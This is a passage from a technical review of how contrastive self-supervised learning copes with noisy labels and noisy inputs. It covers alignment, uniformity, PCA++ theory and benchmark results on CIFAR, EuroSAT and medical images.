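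If it were enough that the encoder never sees the wrong labels, every self-supervised method should help, contrastive or not. Khanal and colleagues tested eight such methods on five medical datasets with symmetric noise of 50 to 80 per cent, passing each pretrained encoder to two robust training methods, DivideMix and Co-teaching. SimCLR, MoCo v2 (which draws its negatives from a long queue of earlier items) and Barlow Twins did best. Training the network to predict how far a picture had been rotated also helped. Two puzzle tasks, in which the network works out the arrangement of shuffled patches, did poorly. Two generative methods, which learn to produce images, did worse than no pretraining at all.

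Pretraining without labels is therefore not enough. The features also have to group pictures in a way that agrees with the classes, as the proof requires, and a network trained to reproduce pixels may not learn such features. The results don't show that the benefit is specific to the contrastive loss. Khanal and colleagues class Barlow Twins as contrastive learning, but it uses no negatives. It trains the embeddings of two views to agree while keeping the coordinates of the embedding from repeating each other. In a direct comparison at 80 per cent noise, Szczecina and colleagues found that SimCLR did better on CIFAR-10 (57.2 against 51.1 per cent) and Barlow Twins did better on CIFAR-100 (30.9 against 23.0 per cent). Both did far better than a random start.

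They also tested newer methods, none of which uses InfoNCE, on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images for classifying land use. The network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. MAE (masked autoencoder) and SimMIM hide parts of an image and learn to reconstruct them. DINO trains one copy of a network to match the output of another, slowly changing copy on a different view. MSN does something similar with part of one view hidden. VICReg matches views and adds loss terms that keep the embeddings from collapsing.

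| Pretraining | Accuracy, clean labels (%) | Accuracy, 40% noise (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 83.2 | 6.8 |
| MAE, on EuroSAT | 95.7 | 92.2 | 3.5 |
| SimMIM, on EuroSAT | 95.4 | 92.6 | 2.9 |
| VICReg, on EuroSAT | 95.3 | 93.6 | 1.7 |
| DINO, on EuroSAT | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.7 |
| MSN, on EuroSAT | 97.6 | 96.2 | 1.4 |
| DINOv2 weights from outside data, fine-tuned | 96.8 | 92.9 | 3.8 |
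| DINOv2 weights from outside data, frozen | 94.4 | 92.6 | 1.9 |

All of the pretraining methods improve on a random start, and Szczecina and colleagues conclude that the gains do not depend on any one self-supervised objective. The methods that match two views lose about half as much accuracy as the two that reconstruct hidden patches. This difference and the failure of the generative methods on medical images suggest that agreement between views contributes more to robustness than pushing negatives apart. The evidence is thin because the EuroSAT comparison leaves out SimCLR and stops at 40 per cent noise.

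XMix provides another test of this kind. Li and colleagues normally use DINOv2, a large non-contrastive model that they adapt to the target pictures without labels. When they replaced it with SimCLR in the version built on DivideMix, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90 per cent noise fell from 91.2 to 87.2 per cent. DivideMix alone scores 76.0. SimCLR therefore gives most of the gain over DivideMix alone, and DINOv2 gives somewhat more, with the help of far more pretraining data.

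Self-supervised pretraining on outside data can also leave a model more fragile. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with DINOv2 and with ImageNet weights on chest X-rays. It measures AUROC, the probability that an X-ray with a given finding scores higher than one without it. On clean labels DINOv3 was the best, at 90.3 per cent. With 40 per cent of the labels corrupted, DINOv3 kept 86.3 per cent of its clean-label score and DINOv2 kept 90.2 per cent of its own. The clean-label ranking reversed, and DINOv3 fell below ImageNet, which scored 80.7 per cent. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, DINOv3 lost 33.9 points and ImageNet lost 1.2.

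## Alignment: discarding what differs between two views

The second premise, that alignment cancels noise, concerns noise in the inputs, such as grain in a photograph or an irrelevant backdrop, rather than wrong labels. For one idealised kind of noise, the premise is a theorem with a very short proof. The theorem assumes that the noise in one view is independent of the noise in the other, but real pairs of views often violate this assumption.

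### Why independent noise cancels

Imagine two microphones recording one speaker from opposite corners of a room. Each picks up the voice, whatever else is making a sound nearby, and the hiss of its own electronics. Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, study pairs of this kind. In simplified notation,

$$x = s + b + e, \qquad x' = s + b' + e'$$

where $s$ is the shared signal, $b$ and $b'$ are the two backgrounds, and $e$ and $e'$ are the noise. All of them are vectors that average to zero, and all are independent of one another.

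Now multiply $x$ by the transpose of $x'$, which gives a table of products between every coordinate of one recording and every coordinate of the other. Expanding the brackets produces nine terms. Eight of them, such as $sb'^\top$ and $be'^\top$, multiply two independent quantities with zero mean, so they average to zero. Only the signal's product with itself survives:

$$\mathbb{E}[x x'^\top] = \mathbb{E}[s s^\top] = \Sigma_s$$

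Multiplying $x$ by itself is different, because the background and the noise then meet their own copies:

$$\mathbb{E}[x x^\top] = \Sigma_s + \Sigma_b + \Sigma_e$$

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of compressing data, works from this second average. It keeps the directions in which $x$ varies most, whatever causes the variation. Suppose the data have two coordinates. The signal has variance 1 along the first, the background has variance 9 along the second, and the noise has variance 1 along both. Then

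$$\mathbb{E}[x x^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x x'^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If PCA is limited to one direction, it keeps the second, which contains no signal. The paired average identifies the first direction, and would still do so if the background were a hundred times stronger.

The link to contrastive training is easiest to see with a linear encoder, $f(x) = V^\top x$. The average similarity of a positive pair is then $\mathrm{tr}(V^\top \Sigma_s V)$, where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This formula doesn't include background or noise, so the perpendicular directions that maximise alignment are those in which the signal is strongest. This holds for averages over unlimited data. In a finite sample, the eight unwanted terms don't cancel completely, and a strong background can make what remains larger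 than the signal.

If the noise is not independent and the two backgrounds have correlation $\rho$, the same calculation gives an average of $\Sigma_s + \rho\,\Sigma_b$. In the example, the background's entry rises from 0 to $9\rho$, which exceeds the signal's entry of 1 once $\rho$ passes about 0.11, so a strong background can exceed the signal even when the two views share only a little of it.

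A photograph and its caption nearly meet the condition, because the photograph's grain has no counterpart in the caption. Two different photographs of cats also come close, because their grain is unrelated. SimCLR, however, makes both views from a single photograph that already contains the noise. Both views therefore have the same grain unless the augmentation alters it, and alignment can discard the grain only if it differs between them.

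### Splitting one noisy input in two

One augmentation that can make the noise differ between views is to divide the input's coordinates between them. In *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021) analyse data of the form $x = Uz + \xi$, where the $r$ perpendicular columns of $U$ span the signal and $\xi$ is noise that is uncorrelated between coordinates but may be stronger in some than in others. The augmentation assigns each coordinate to one of the two views by a coin flip and sets it to zero in the other, so no coordinate's noise appears in both.

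Products of two different coordinates still contribute to the paired average, but the square of a single coordinate never does. In the table of products this deletes the diagonal, which is exactly where uncorrelated noise sits. Take four coordinates and a signal that affects them all equally, along the direction (½, ½, ½, ½), with variance 4. Let the noise have variance 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in each of the others:

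$$\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction of greatest variance is about (0.97, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), which is mostly the noisy coordinate and lies 45 degrees from the signal. Replacing the diagonal of the covariance matrix with zeros changes the leading direction to (½, ½, ½, ½), which is the signal direction.

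Ji and colleagues turn this into a comparison with autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. A linear autoencoder is equivalent to PCA. They measure error as the distance between the true signal directions and the learned ones, which runs from 0 to $\sqrt{r}$. When the noise is strong relative to the signal, the autoencoder's error stays above a fixed fraction of the maximum however much data there is. The contrastive error, with $d$ coordinates and $n$ samples, is at most of order

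$$\frac{r^{3/2}}{d}\log d + \sqrt{\frac{dr}{n}}$$

The square-root term is ordinary sampling error and vanishes as the amount of data grows. The other term arises because masking deletes the diagonal, which removes some signal along with the noise. This term is small when the signal is spread over many coordinates, as Ji and colleagues assume. In their simulations, the contrastive error fell as $d$ or $n$ grew, while the autoencoder's error hardly changed.

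Masking doesn't help the autoencoder in this analysis, because the autoencoder reconstructs each masked view from that same view, which leaves the noisy diagonal of the covariance matrix in place. The theorem does not cover masked autoencoders such as MAE, which predict the hidden patches from the visible ones. Its noise model also fits sensor noise better than scenery. Ji and colleagues mention grass and sky as examples of noise, but patches of grass look much alike, so hiding half the picture does not make the backgrounds of the two views independent.

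When both views of an input contain the same noise, contrastive learning can produce embeddings that mostly encode that noise. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) follows the training of a small non-linear network step by step. Each input contains a few active features from a large dictionary, plus dense noise that affects every coordinate and is much larger in total. Without augmentation, the positive pair is the same input twice. Training still brings the loss close to zero, but each input's embedding points in almost the same direction as the embedding of its noise alone. A linear model trained on these embeddings then fails at simple prediction tasks, regardless of how many labels it gets.

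To pick the positive out from the negatives, the encoder needs something that identifies each input. Noise does this perfectly because no two inputs have similar noise, while the useful features identify an input less well because many inputs share them. Once the two views are complementary halves of the input, the noise in one half carries no information about the noise in the other. A feature that spreads over the whole input can still be detected from either half, so matching the views strengthens the features but not the noise. Wen and Li call this feature decoupling and prove that the trained network then removes nearly all the noise from the embedding.

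Their experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest something similar happens with real augmentations. With cropping alone, the network kept features that were dense mixtures of colour, presumably because two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours. Adding colour distortion removed some of these features, and the network learned edges and shapes much better.

### Noise that both views carry

Ordinary augmentations were not designed with any particular noise in mind. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) study how closely an augmentation has to match the noise before a method discards that noise. They use "joint embedding" for methods that compare the embeddings of two views, including contrastive methods and methods without negatives, such as BYOL and DINO. Reconstruction methods, such as MAE, predict the original input.

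In their model each image has noise of variance $g$ that stays with it throughout training. The augmentation adds fresh noise of the same kind to every view, $\alpha$ times as strong, so $\alpha = 0$ means that it ignores the noise altogether. Other augmentations add variance $\theta$ to the signal, which has variance $s$. The encoder is linear, and its outputs must be uncorrelated with equal variance, a constraint that stands in for the push between negatives. With one signal direction, and no other augmentation acting on the noise, their condition for success reduces to

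$$\frac{s}{s+\theta} > \frac{1}{1+\alpha^2}$$

Each side is the share of a direction's variance that is common to the two views. The method keeps the directions where this share is largest. If the augmentation leaves the noise unchanged, the noise has a share of 1, and the method keeps it ahead of any signal that the augmentation changes even slightly. The variance $g$ cancels out, so faint noise matters as much as strong noise.

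Reconstruction instead requires $\alpha^2$ to exceed $g(s+\theta)/s^2 - 1$, so the variance of the noise does matter. With $s = 1$ and $\theta = 0.25$, the two requirements compare as follows.

| Variance of the noise (signal = 1) | Matching needed, joint embedding | Matching needed, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | α > 0.5 | none |
| 1 | α > 0.5 | α > 0.5 |
| 10 | α > 0.5 | α > 3.4 |
| 100 | α > 0.5 | α > 11.1 |

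Reconstruction is safer when the noise is weak, because a model that has to rebuild its input first learns the features with the most variance. Joint embedding is safer when the noise is strong, and in this example the switch happens where the noise and the signal have equal variance.

The thresholds in the table apply even with unlimited data, but supervised learning has no such threshold. Van Assel and colleagues prove that a linear model trained with labels recovers the right solution given enough samples, whatever the augmentation, because examples with the same label contain independent draws of the noise. Augmentation may not supply this independent noise. Ji and colleagues reach a related result for contrastive learning with correct labels, where the error term due to masking disappears when the positives are different items of one class.

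A watermark is a simple example of noise that both views share. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes an experiment that pasted handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs, so that both views of a photograph showed the same digit. As the number of distinct digit images rose, a linear probe became better at reading the digits and much worse at recognising the objects. Changing the batch size or the layers at the end of the network hardly changed this trade-off. A supervised network trained on the same pictures with the ImageNet labels was barely affected.

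The number of photographs that share a digit matters because an encoder cannot use a digit that appears on thousands of them to tell the anchor's partner from the negatives, whereas a rare digit nearly identifies the photograph. By the same reasoning, a logo stamped identically on every picture should do little harm, but a timestamp should do a lot because it varies between pictures. Noise that stays constant within a recording but differs between recordings is like the timestamp, which fits Gulati and Nemenman's finding that such noise crowded out the motion they wanted their encoders to learn.

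The unwanted feature can be an ordinary property of the data as well as damage. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that an encoder can minimise InfoNCE while suppressing some features entirely, so long as the others suffice to tell items apart. Its experiments use Trifeature, a set of images that vary in colour, shape and texture. When the temperature was high, which made the negatives easy to reject, the encoder represented colour well and the other two poorly. Colour was the easy feature to use, since a linear probe could read it well even from an untrained network. Harder negatives, which an encoder cannot reject by the easy feature alone, push it to represent the other features too. A low loss therefore does not show that a trained model has kept the signal.

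### Augmentations that remove the signal

Stronger augmentation removes more noise, but it can also remove more signal. In the condition above, raising $\theta$ from 0.25 to 4 lowers the views' agreement on the signal from 80 to 20 per cent, and the matching noise must then be four times as strong ($\alpha > 2$ instead of 0.5) for the signal to dominate. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) points out that every augmentation assumes something is irrelevant, and that a wrong assumption can hurt later tasks. For example, colour distortion helps an encoder recognise cars of any colour, but may make it worse at telling similar birds apart by their plumage.

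In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) considered this explanation for why SimCLR did much worse than supervised training on iNat21, a collection of plant and animal photographs covering 10,000 species. A linear probe on SimCLR features reached 49.3 per cent accuracy, while a network trained with labels reached 79.1 per cent. The supervised network was trained on all 2.7 million pictures and SimCLR on one million, though SimCLR gained little from data beyond about half a million. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, 64.4 against 74.1 per cent. SimCLR nearly matched the supervised network at separating kingdoms, such as animals from plants, but fell further behind as the categories became finer.

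Cole and colleagues doubt that colour distortion fully explains the pattern, because a milder version appears on ImageNet, the dataset for which SimCLR's augmentations were tuned. They hypothesize that the contrastive loss groups images by overall visual similarity, and that subtle differences between species are seldom useful for matching two views. If so, gentler augmentations would recover only part of the lost performance.

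### Training on corrupted images

In theory, noise in the training inputs should harm self-supervised contrastive learning more than supervised learning, unless the augmentation matches the noise. The results of the pixel-noise test in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, which used a ResNet-18, are consistent with this prediction.

| Method | Clean CIFAR-10 (%) | With pixel noise (%) | Share of clean accuracy kept |
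|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.8 | 68.3 | 74% |
| Supervised contrastive (SupCon) | 93.5 | 56.5 | 60% |
| Self-supervised contrastive (SimCLR) | 84.4 | 41.0 | 49% |

With heavy label noise, SimCLR ranked first instead of last. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, it scored 49.4 per cent when each label had a 70 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 29.3 per cent for cross-entropy and 21.3 per cent for SupCon.

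Two theoretical results help explain the middle row of the table. SupCon pairs different photographs of the same class, and their pixel noise is independent, so SupCon should cancel noise that SimCLR cannot. SimCLR's crops often overlap, unlike the complementary halves in the proofs, so both views contain the same noise in the overlapping region. The linear theory doesn't explain why SupCon trails cross-entropy by 12 points, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

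Changing the contrastive loss did not help much. RINCE, a variant designed for pairs whose members don't belong together, scored 37.5 per cent without labels, below SimCLR. The best of the supervised contrastive variants, which replaces the average embedding of a class with its median, scored 59.1 per cent. A version of cross-entropy built to tolerate wrong labels scored highest, at 70.2 per cent.

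The type of damage matters as much as the amount. Cole and colleagues corrupted each ImageNet photograph once, before pretraining, then trained and tested a linear classifier on the clean originals, so any loss of accuracy came from the encoder. Halving the resolution and enlarging the picture again lowered SimCLR's accuracy by around 15 per cent, and reducing the resolution to a quarter lowered it by around 34 per cent. Supervised pretraining lost much less accuracy in both cases. Heavy JPEG compression and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, harmed SimCLR far less than the loss of resolution did.

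In their salt-and-pepper test, Cole and colleagues altered each colour value with a probability of only 1 per cent, whereas the CIFAR-10 noise changed every pixel by a large amount, so the two results need not conflict. Reduced resolution is a different problem from added noise because it removes fine texture from every picture, and matching views cannot restore information that neither view contains. Cole and colleagues suggest this loss of texture as one reason for the damage, since convolutional networks such as theirs rely heavily on texture.

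In one of two sets of experiments with noise fixed to each image, Van Assel and colleagues raised the severity of three corruptions (pixelation, Gaussian noise and zoom blur) from lowest to highest on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. MAE lost an average of 25.1 per cent of its accuracy, DINO 10.5 per cent and BYOL 12.4 per cent. Under Gaussian noise, MAE fell from 61.6 to 44.8 per cent and DINO, on the same type of network, from 67.6 to 59.0. This supports the prediction that joint embedding is more robust to strong noise than reconstruction is. Neither DINO nor BYOL uses a contrastive loss, though, so the advantage seems to come from matching views in general.

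One study compared SimCLR with supervised training on CIFAR-10, using the same augmentations for both. Accuracy fell for both as the corruption increased, but much faster for SimCLR. Under fog and frost, the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80 to about 40 per cent.

Contrastive loss does appear to improve robustness at test time, which is a separate question. In *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021), adding a self-supervised contrastive loss to cross-entropy improved accuracy by 5.2 per cent on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers find unusually hard, and by 4.4 per cent on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. All of those models had trained on clean ImageNet photographs, so they had learned the signal before they had to find it in harder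 images. A model that trains on corrupted images may never learn it.

The theory also implies that adding the noise to the augmentations should help. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 in 16 ways at five strengths, then applied a mild form of the same corruption as the last augmentation of each SimCLR view. With fog at strength 4, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 67.1 per cent. Adding the corruption helped in most settings for 14 of the 16 types; for spatter and brightness, SimCLR did best without it. For frost and snow it helped when the original corruption was severe, and for JPEG compression and impulse noise (random extreme pixels) when it was slight.

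The remedy requires knowing what the noise is. An engineer who knows that a camera produces a certain grain can add similar grain to every view, but this is usually impossible with a million photographs from unknown sources. Supervised training has an advantage in that case, because correct labels show which differences between pictures to ignore even when nobody has identified the noise.

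## Uniformity: spreading embeddings so that noise cannot dominate

Matching two views in a finite dataset does not remove all of the background, and a strong background can then drown out the signal. The third premise is that uniformity, the even spread of embeddings, prevents this. The clearest proof comes from Wu and colleagues, who also supplied the two-microphone model. They compare a method that only aligns the pairs with one that also forces the embeddings to spread evenly.

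### What alignment leaves behind

Written out direction by direction, their model of a pair is

$$x = Aw + Bh + \varepsilon, \qquad x^+ = Aw + Bh' + \varepsilon'$$

The columns of $A$ are the signal directions and the columns of $B$ the background directions. The two members share the signal strengths $w$ but not the background strengths $h$ and $h'$, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. From $n$ pairs, one can compute the average product between the two members:

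$$S^+ = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i x_i^{+\top} + x_i^+ x_i^\top\right)$$

The alignment-only method, PCA+, keeps the perpendicular directions in which $S^+$ is largest. With unlimited data, $S^+$ contains only signal, by the cancellation argument of the previous section.

Suppose we have 1,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, with one signal direction of variance $\lambda_A = 10$ and one background direction of variance $\lambda_B = 10{,}000$. The average of 1,000 independent products with mean zero is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{1000}$ of their standard deviation, which is 10,000 for the background. The background therefore leaves an entry of about 316 in $S^+$, some thirty times larger than the signal's 10. Reducing this error to 10 would take about a million samples.

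A different leftover does not shrink at all if the number of dimensions grows with the number of samples. It comes from products of the background with the noise. Each of these is small, about 2 in this example, but there is one for every dimension, and together they form a vector of length $\sqrt{\lambda_B d/(2n)} \approx 71$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Wu and colleagues prove that the direction $\hat v$ found by PCA+ therefore obeys

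$$\lim\,(\hat v^\top e_1)^2 \le \frac{2\lambda_A}{\sqrt{\lambda_B\, c}}, \qquad c = d/n$$

where $e_1$ is the true signal direction. The left side is the squared overlap, which is 1 if the method has found the signal and 0 if it has found something perpendicular to it. In the example the bound is 20/100, or 0.2, so the learned direction lies at least 63 degrees from the signal.

### Dividing by the total variance

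The second method, PCA++, maximises the same quantity under a different constraint:

$$\max_V\ \mathrm{tr}(V^\top S^+ V) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\top S V = I$$

Here $S$ is the ordinary covariance of the data, which includes signal, background and noise. The constraint forces the output features to have identity covariance, meaning that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. This is a strict form of uniformity, since the output has to vary equally in every direction. When there is only one output feature, the problem amounts to maximising the ratio

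$$R(v) = \frac{v^\top S^+ v}{v^\top S v}$$

which is the share of a direction's variance that the two members of a pair have in common. A strong background direction gains nothing from its strength, because the same strength appears in the denominator.

| Direction | Typical entry in $S^+$ | Total variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Background | 316 (left over by chance) | 10,001 | 0.03 |

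Dividing by the variance handles the one direction where the variance is large, but it can cause large errors in the many directions where it is small. When there are about as many dimensions as samples, some combinations of coordinates hardly vary in the sample by chance, and dividing by their near-zero variance turns a tiny residual into an enormous ratio. In simulations with a signal of 10 and a background of 500, the estimates became erratic once the dimensions outnumbered the samples. Wu and colleagues solve this by truncating $S$ to its $s$ strongest directions before dividing.

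The same problem appears outside contrastive learning. Whitening means rescaling data so that every direction has equal variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening with the raw sample covariance works badly when the number of noise features is close to the number of samples, because the classifier can then fit its training labels using faint noise directions that whitening has amplified. With fewer noise features, the classifier is very unlikely to manage this, and with many more, it can spread the fit over them in smaller amounts.

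With truncation, the squared error of PCA++ (one minus the squared overlap, when there is one signal direction) converges to

$$1 - \frac{1 - c/\lambda_A^2}{1 + c/\lambda_A}$$

where $\lambda_A$ is the variance of the weakest signal direction. For a signal of 10 and as many dimensions as samples, this is 1 − 0.99/1.1, or 0.1, which puts the learned direction about 18 degrees from the signal. The background strength does not appear in the formula, so a background of a million would give the same limit.

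| Dimensions per sample ($c$) | Squared overlap, PCA+ (at most) | Squared overlap, PCA++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0 |

The remaining error is the error ordinary PCA would make in locating a direction of strength 10 among the noise. PCA can find both strong directions but cannot determine which is the signal. The pairs and the division together identify the signal direction.

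If the two backgrounds have correlation $\rho$, the background's ratio is almost exactly $\rho$, so with plenty of data PCA++ still ranks the signal above the background as long as $\rho$ is below about 0.91. PCA+ does so only if $10{,}000\rho$ is below 10, which requires $\rho$ to be below 0.001. Uniformity therefore protects well against noise that the two views partly share, but not against noise that they share completely, such as a timestamp in both crops of a photograph, because that noise can have a higher ratio than the signal.

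### Simulations, digits and blood cells

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with five signal directions (variances 10 to 20) and five background directions, holding the ratio of dimensions to samples at 0.4. The error in the table is the sine of the largest angle between the true and learned signal directions, so 1 means the method missed at least one signal direction entirely. The formula predicts an error of 0.205 for PCA++ in every row.

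| Background variances | Samples | PCA | PCA+ | PCA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 | 100 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.304 |
| 100 to 500 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.225 |
| 100 to 500 | 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.212 |
| 25 to 100 | 100 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.293 |
| 25 to 100 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.713 | 0.227 |
| 25 to 100 | 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.222 | 0.212 |

Under the milder background, alignment alone nearly catches up at 5,000 samples, although its results still vary much more from run to run. So uniformity matters most when the background is strong or there is little data.

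In the headline comparisons, PCA++ uses truncation and PCA+ does not, so some of PCA++'s lead may come from discarding weak directions rather than from uniformity. Truncation alone would not be enough in the worked example, because the leftover of 316 lies along the strongest direction, which truncation keeps.

The paper also tests canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a classical method that divides by the variance of both views instead of one. CCA did well with few dimensions but failed almost completely once the number of dimensions reached half the number of samples. At that point the two views together have as many coordinates as there are samples, so CCA can find perfect correlations that are meaningless. How a method divides by variance, and what it discards first, evidently matters as much as whether it divides.

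The evidence from real data is more limited. In one test, the pairs were 5,000 composites of a handwritten 0 or 1 and a patch of grass. Two-dimensional plots show that PCA did not separate the digits, PCA+ separated them partly, and PCA++ separated them clearly along its first direction. The paper gives no accuracy figure. It is also hard to judge how difficult the test was, because the paper's formula for the data puts grass in only one picture of each pair, which does not match its verbal description.

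The other test used blood cells from eight donors, some treated with interferon-β, a protein that activates immune cells. Each cell is represented by a list of gene activity levels. Wu and colleagues matched 9,268 treated cells with similar untreated cells from the same donor and looked for the structure that treatment leaves unchanged. They scored how much the embeddings separated treated from untreated cells, with lower scores better. For B cells the scores were 0.298 for PCA, 0.024 for PCA+ and 0.005 for PCA++. For all cells together they were 0.148, 0.014 and 0.017. Alignment therefore produced most of the gain, and uniformity added a little for some cell types and nothing overall. The score measures only mixing, so an encoder that put every cell on one point would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues also note that PCA++ made the cell types slightly less distinct.

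### What the proof requires

The encoder in the proof is linear, so the theorem does not directly apply to deep networks. Wu and colleagues relaxed several of the other assumptions in simulation. Replacing the normal distributions with a bounded one made almost no difference, but letting signal and background overlap increased the error more. If a direction has signal variance 10 and background variance 50, its ratio falls from 0.91 to 10/61, or 0.16, because the division shrinks signal that shares a direction with background. With two overlapping directions, a strong background and ten samples per dimension, the error was 0.254, compared with the 0.104 that the theory predicts without overlap. The gap disappeared at nearly two dimensions per sample because ordinary sampling error was much larger there.

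If a signal's variance is below a threshold of $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the noise variance, the signal leaves no visible trace in the sample covariance, and no PCA-type method can recover it from there. The last row of the earlier table shows an overlap of 0 because, with 100 dimensions per sample, the threshold is 10, which is exactly the strength of the signal.

Choosing $s$ for truncation is difficult. The background directions are the strongest, so they come first, and $s$ must be large enough to include the signal directions after them. The simulations set $s$ to the total number of background and signal directions (2 for one of each, 10 for five of each), but a real user would not know that number. The paper suggests keeping at least enough directions to cover, say, 90 per cent of the variance. In the worked example, the background direction alone accounts for 91 per cent, so a user who kept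 only that minimum would discard the signal.

The user must also choose how many features to extract. Since every output feature must have variance 1, extracting five features from data with two signal directions yields three features of noise, rescaled to the same variance as the signal.

### The same division inside InfoNCE

PCA++ requires uniformity, whereas InfoNCE only encourages it. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) show that the two are closely related. They replace InfoNCE with a formula that equals it, up to a constant, when the embeddings are normally distributed and the batch is infinitely large. In experiments, the formula gave almost the same results as InfoNCE.

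For a linear layer on fixed features, they can then compute the best solution exactly. Each direction $k$ has a cost $\kappa_k$, the average squared difference between two views divided by the total variance. In the paired model this cost equals $2(1-R)$, so the cheapest directions are the ones PCA++ would choose. The embedding has a fixed total variance to distribute. An algorithm called waterfilling hands it out in small portions, each time to the direction where the quantity

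$$\kappa_k - \frac{\tau}{P_k+\tau} - \left(\frac{\tau}{P_k+\tau}\right)^2$$

is lowest, where $P_k$ is the variance that the direction already has and $\tau$ is the temperature. The last two terms shrink as $P_k$ grows, so a direction becomes less attractive as it fills up. Directions that never receive anything drop out, which is a built-in form of truncation. Torralba and Weiss call the outcome partial whitening.

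In the worked example, the signal has an alignment penalty of 0.18. The background and the 998 noise directions each have a penalty of 2, because their two views are unrelated. At a temperature of 0.5, all the variance goes to the signal. At 0.1, the signal direction fills up, and about 42 per cent of the variance goes to the other 999 directions. The background gets no more than any of the others, so this strong nuisance is still under control, but the embedding now contains a large amount of faint noise. With two equally strong signal directions, all the variance stays in the signal at that temperature. Uniformity therefore protects the signal when there is enough of it to fill the space that the loss tries to occupy, and dilutes it otherwise.

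Natural images show the same compromise. Their low frequencies, which are slow variations in brightness, carry far more power than fine detail. Torralba and Weiss find that the best simple network concentrates on the middle frequencies, because whitening favours frequencies with little power, while robustness to noise, which they encourage by adding noise as an augmentation, favours those with a lot. On CIFAR-10, whitening the 32 leading PCA directions, without any training, gave about the same accuracy as most of their small contrastive networks. A full set of modern augmentations did better, so whitening explains only part of what larger systems learn.

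Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, go further and dispute the picture of uniformity as a force that opposes alignment across the whole sphere. They describe the embeddings as a density $\rho$ and show that, with many negatives and a low temperature, InfoNCE approaches

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int U(z)\,\rho(z)\,dz - H(\rho)$$

where $U(z)$ is the negative of the average similarity between an embedding at point $z$ and its positives, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the density is even. If $U$ is fixed, exactly one density minimises this expression, and it is proportional to $e^{-U(z)/\tau}$. Suppose positive pairs have an average similarity of 1.0 in one region of the sphere and 0.8 in another. At a temperature of 0.1 the first region is about 7 times as dense as the second, and at 0.02 about 22,000 times. Alignment decides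 where the embeddings go, and entropy spreads them out within the well-aligned region. Cai and colleagues call uniformity a "tie-breaker" for this reason.

Their account agrees with the older one when an encoder can align its pairs equally well everywhere, because $U$ is then flat and the best density covers the whole sphere. It also explains why uniformity does not remove noise that both views share. Such noise aligns perfectly, so it lies in the region where the embeddings spread out. However, the analysis holds $U$ fixed, while real training changes it at every step.

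With image-text pairs, each encoder instead spreads its embeddings relative to those of the other, and the formula gains a term that rewards a difference between the densities of the image and text embeddings. When Cai and colleagues replaced some captions with captions from other images that shared an object category, the image and text embeddings moved further apart overall and retrieval got worse.

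### When embeddings spread too far

Spreading embeddings evenly also means pushing apart items of the same class, a conflict that Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, named the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. Tolerance is the average similarity between embeddings of the same class:

$$T = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\cdot \mathbb{1}_{l(x)=l(y)}\right]$$

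where $l(x)$ is the label of $x$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. Lowering the temperature spreads the embeddings more evenly but also breaks up the classes. Wang and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at several temperatures and measured both properties along with the accuracy of a linear probe. Their uniformity score reverses the sign of the usual loss, so higher means more even.

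| Temperature | Uniformity | Tolerance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 3.86 | 0.10 | 51.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.60 | 0.27 | 56.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.18 | 0.33 | 51.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.96 | 0.34 | 48.3 |

The most uniform encoder is not the best one. Accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3 on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of street numbers) and ImageNet-100. Maximizing tolerance does not work either, since an encoder that maps every input to the same point has the highest possible tolerance. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes the same trade-off and proposes a temperature that adapts during training, on the grounds that no fixed value can serve both uniformity and tolerance.

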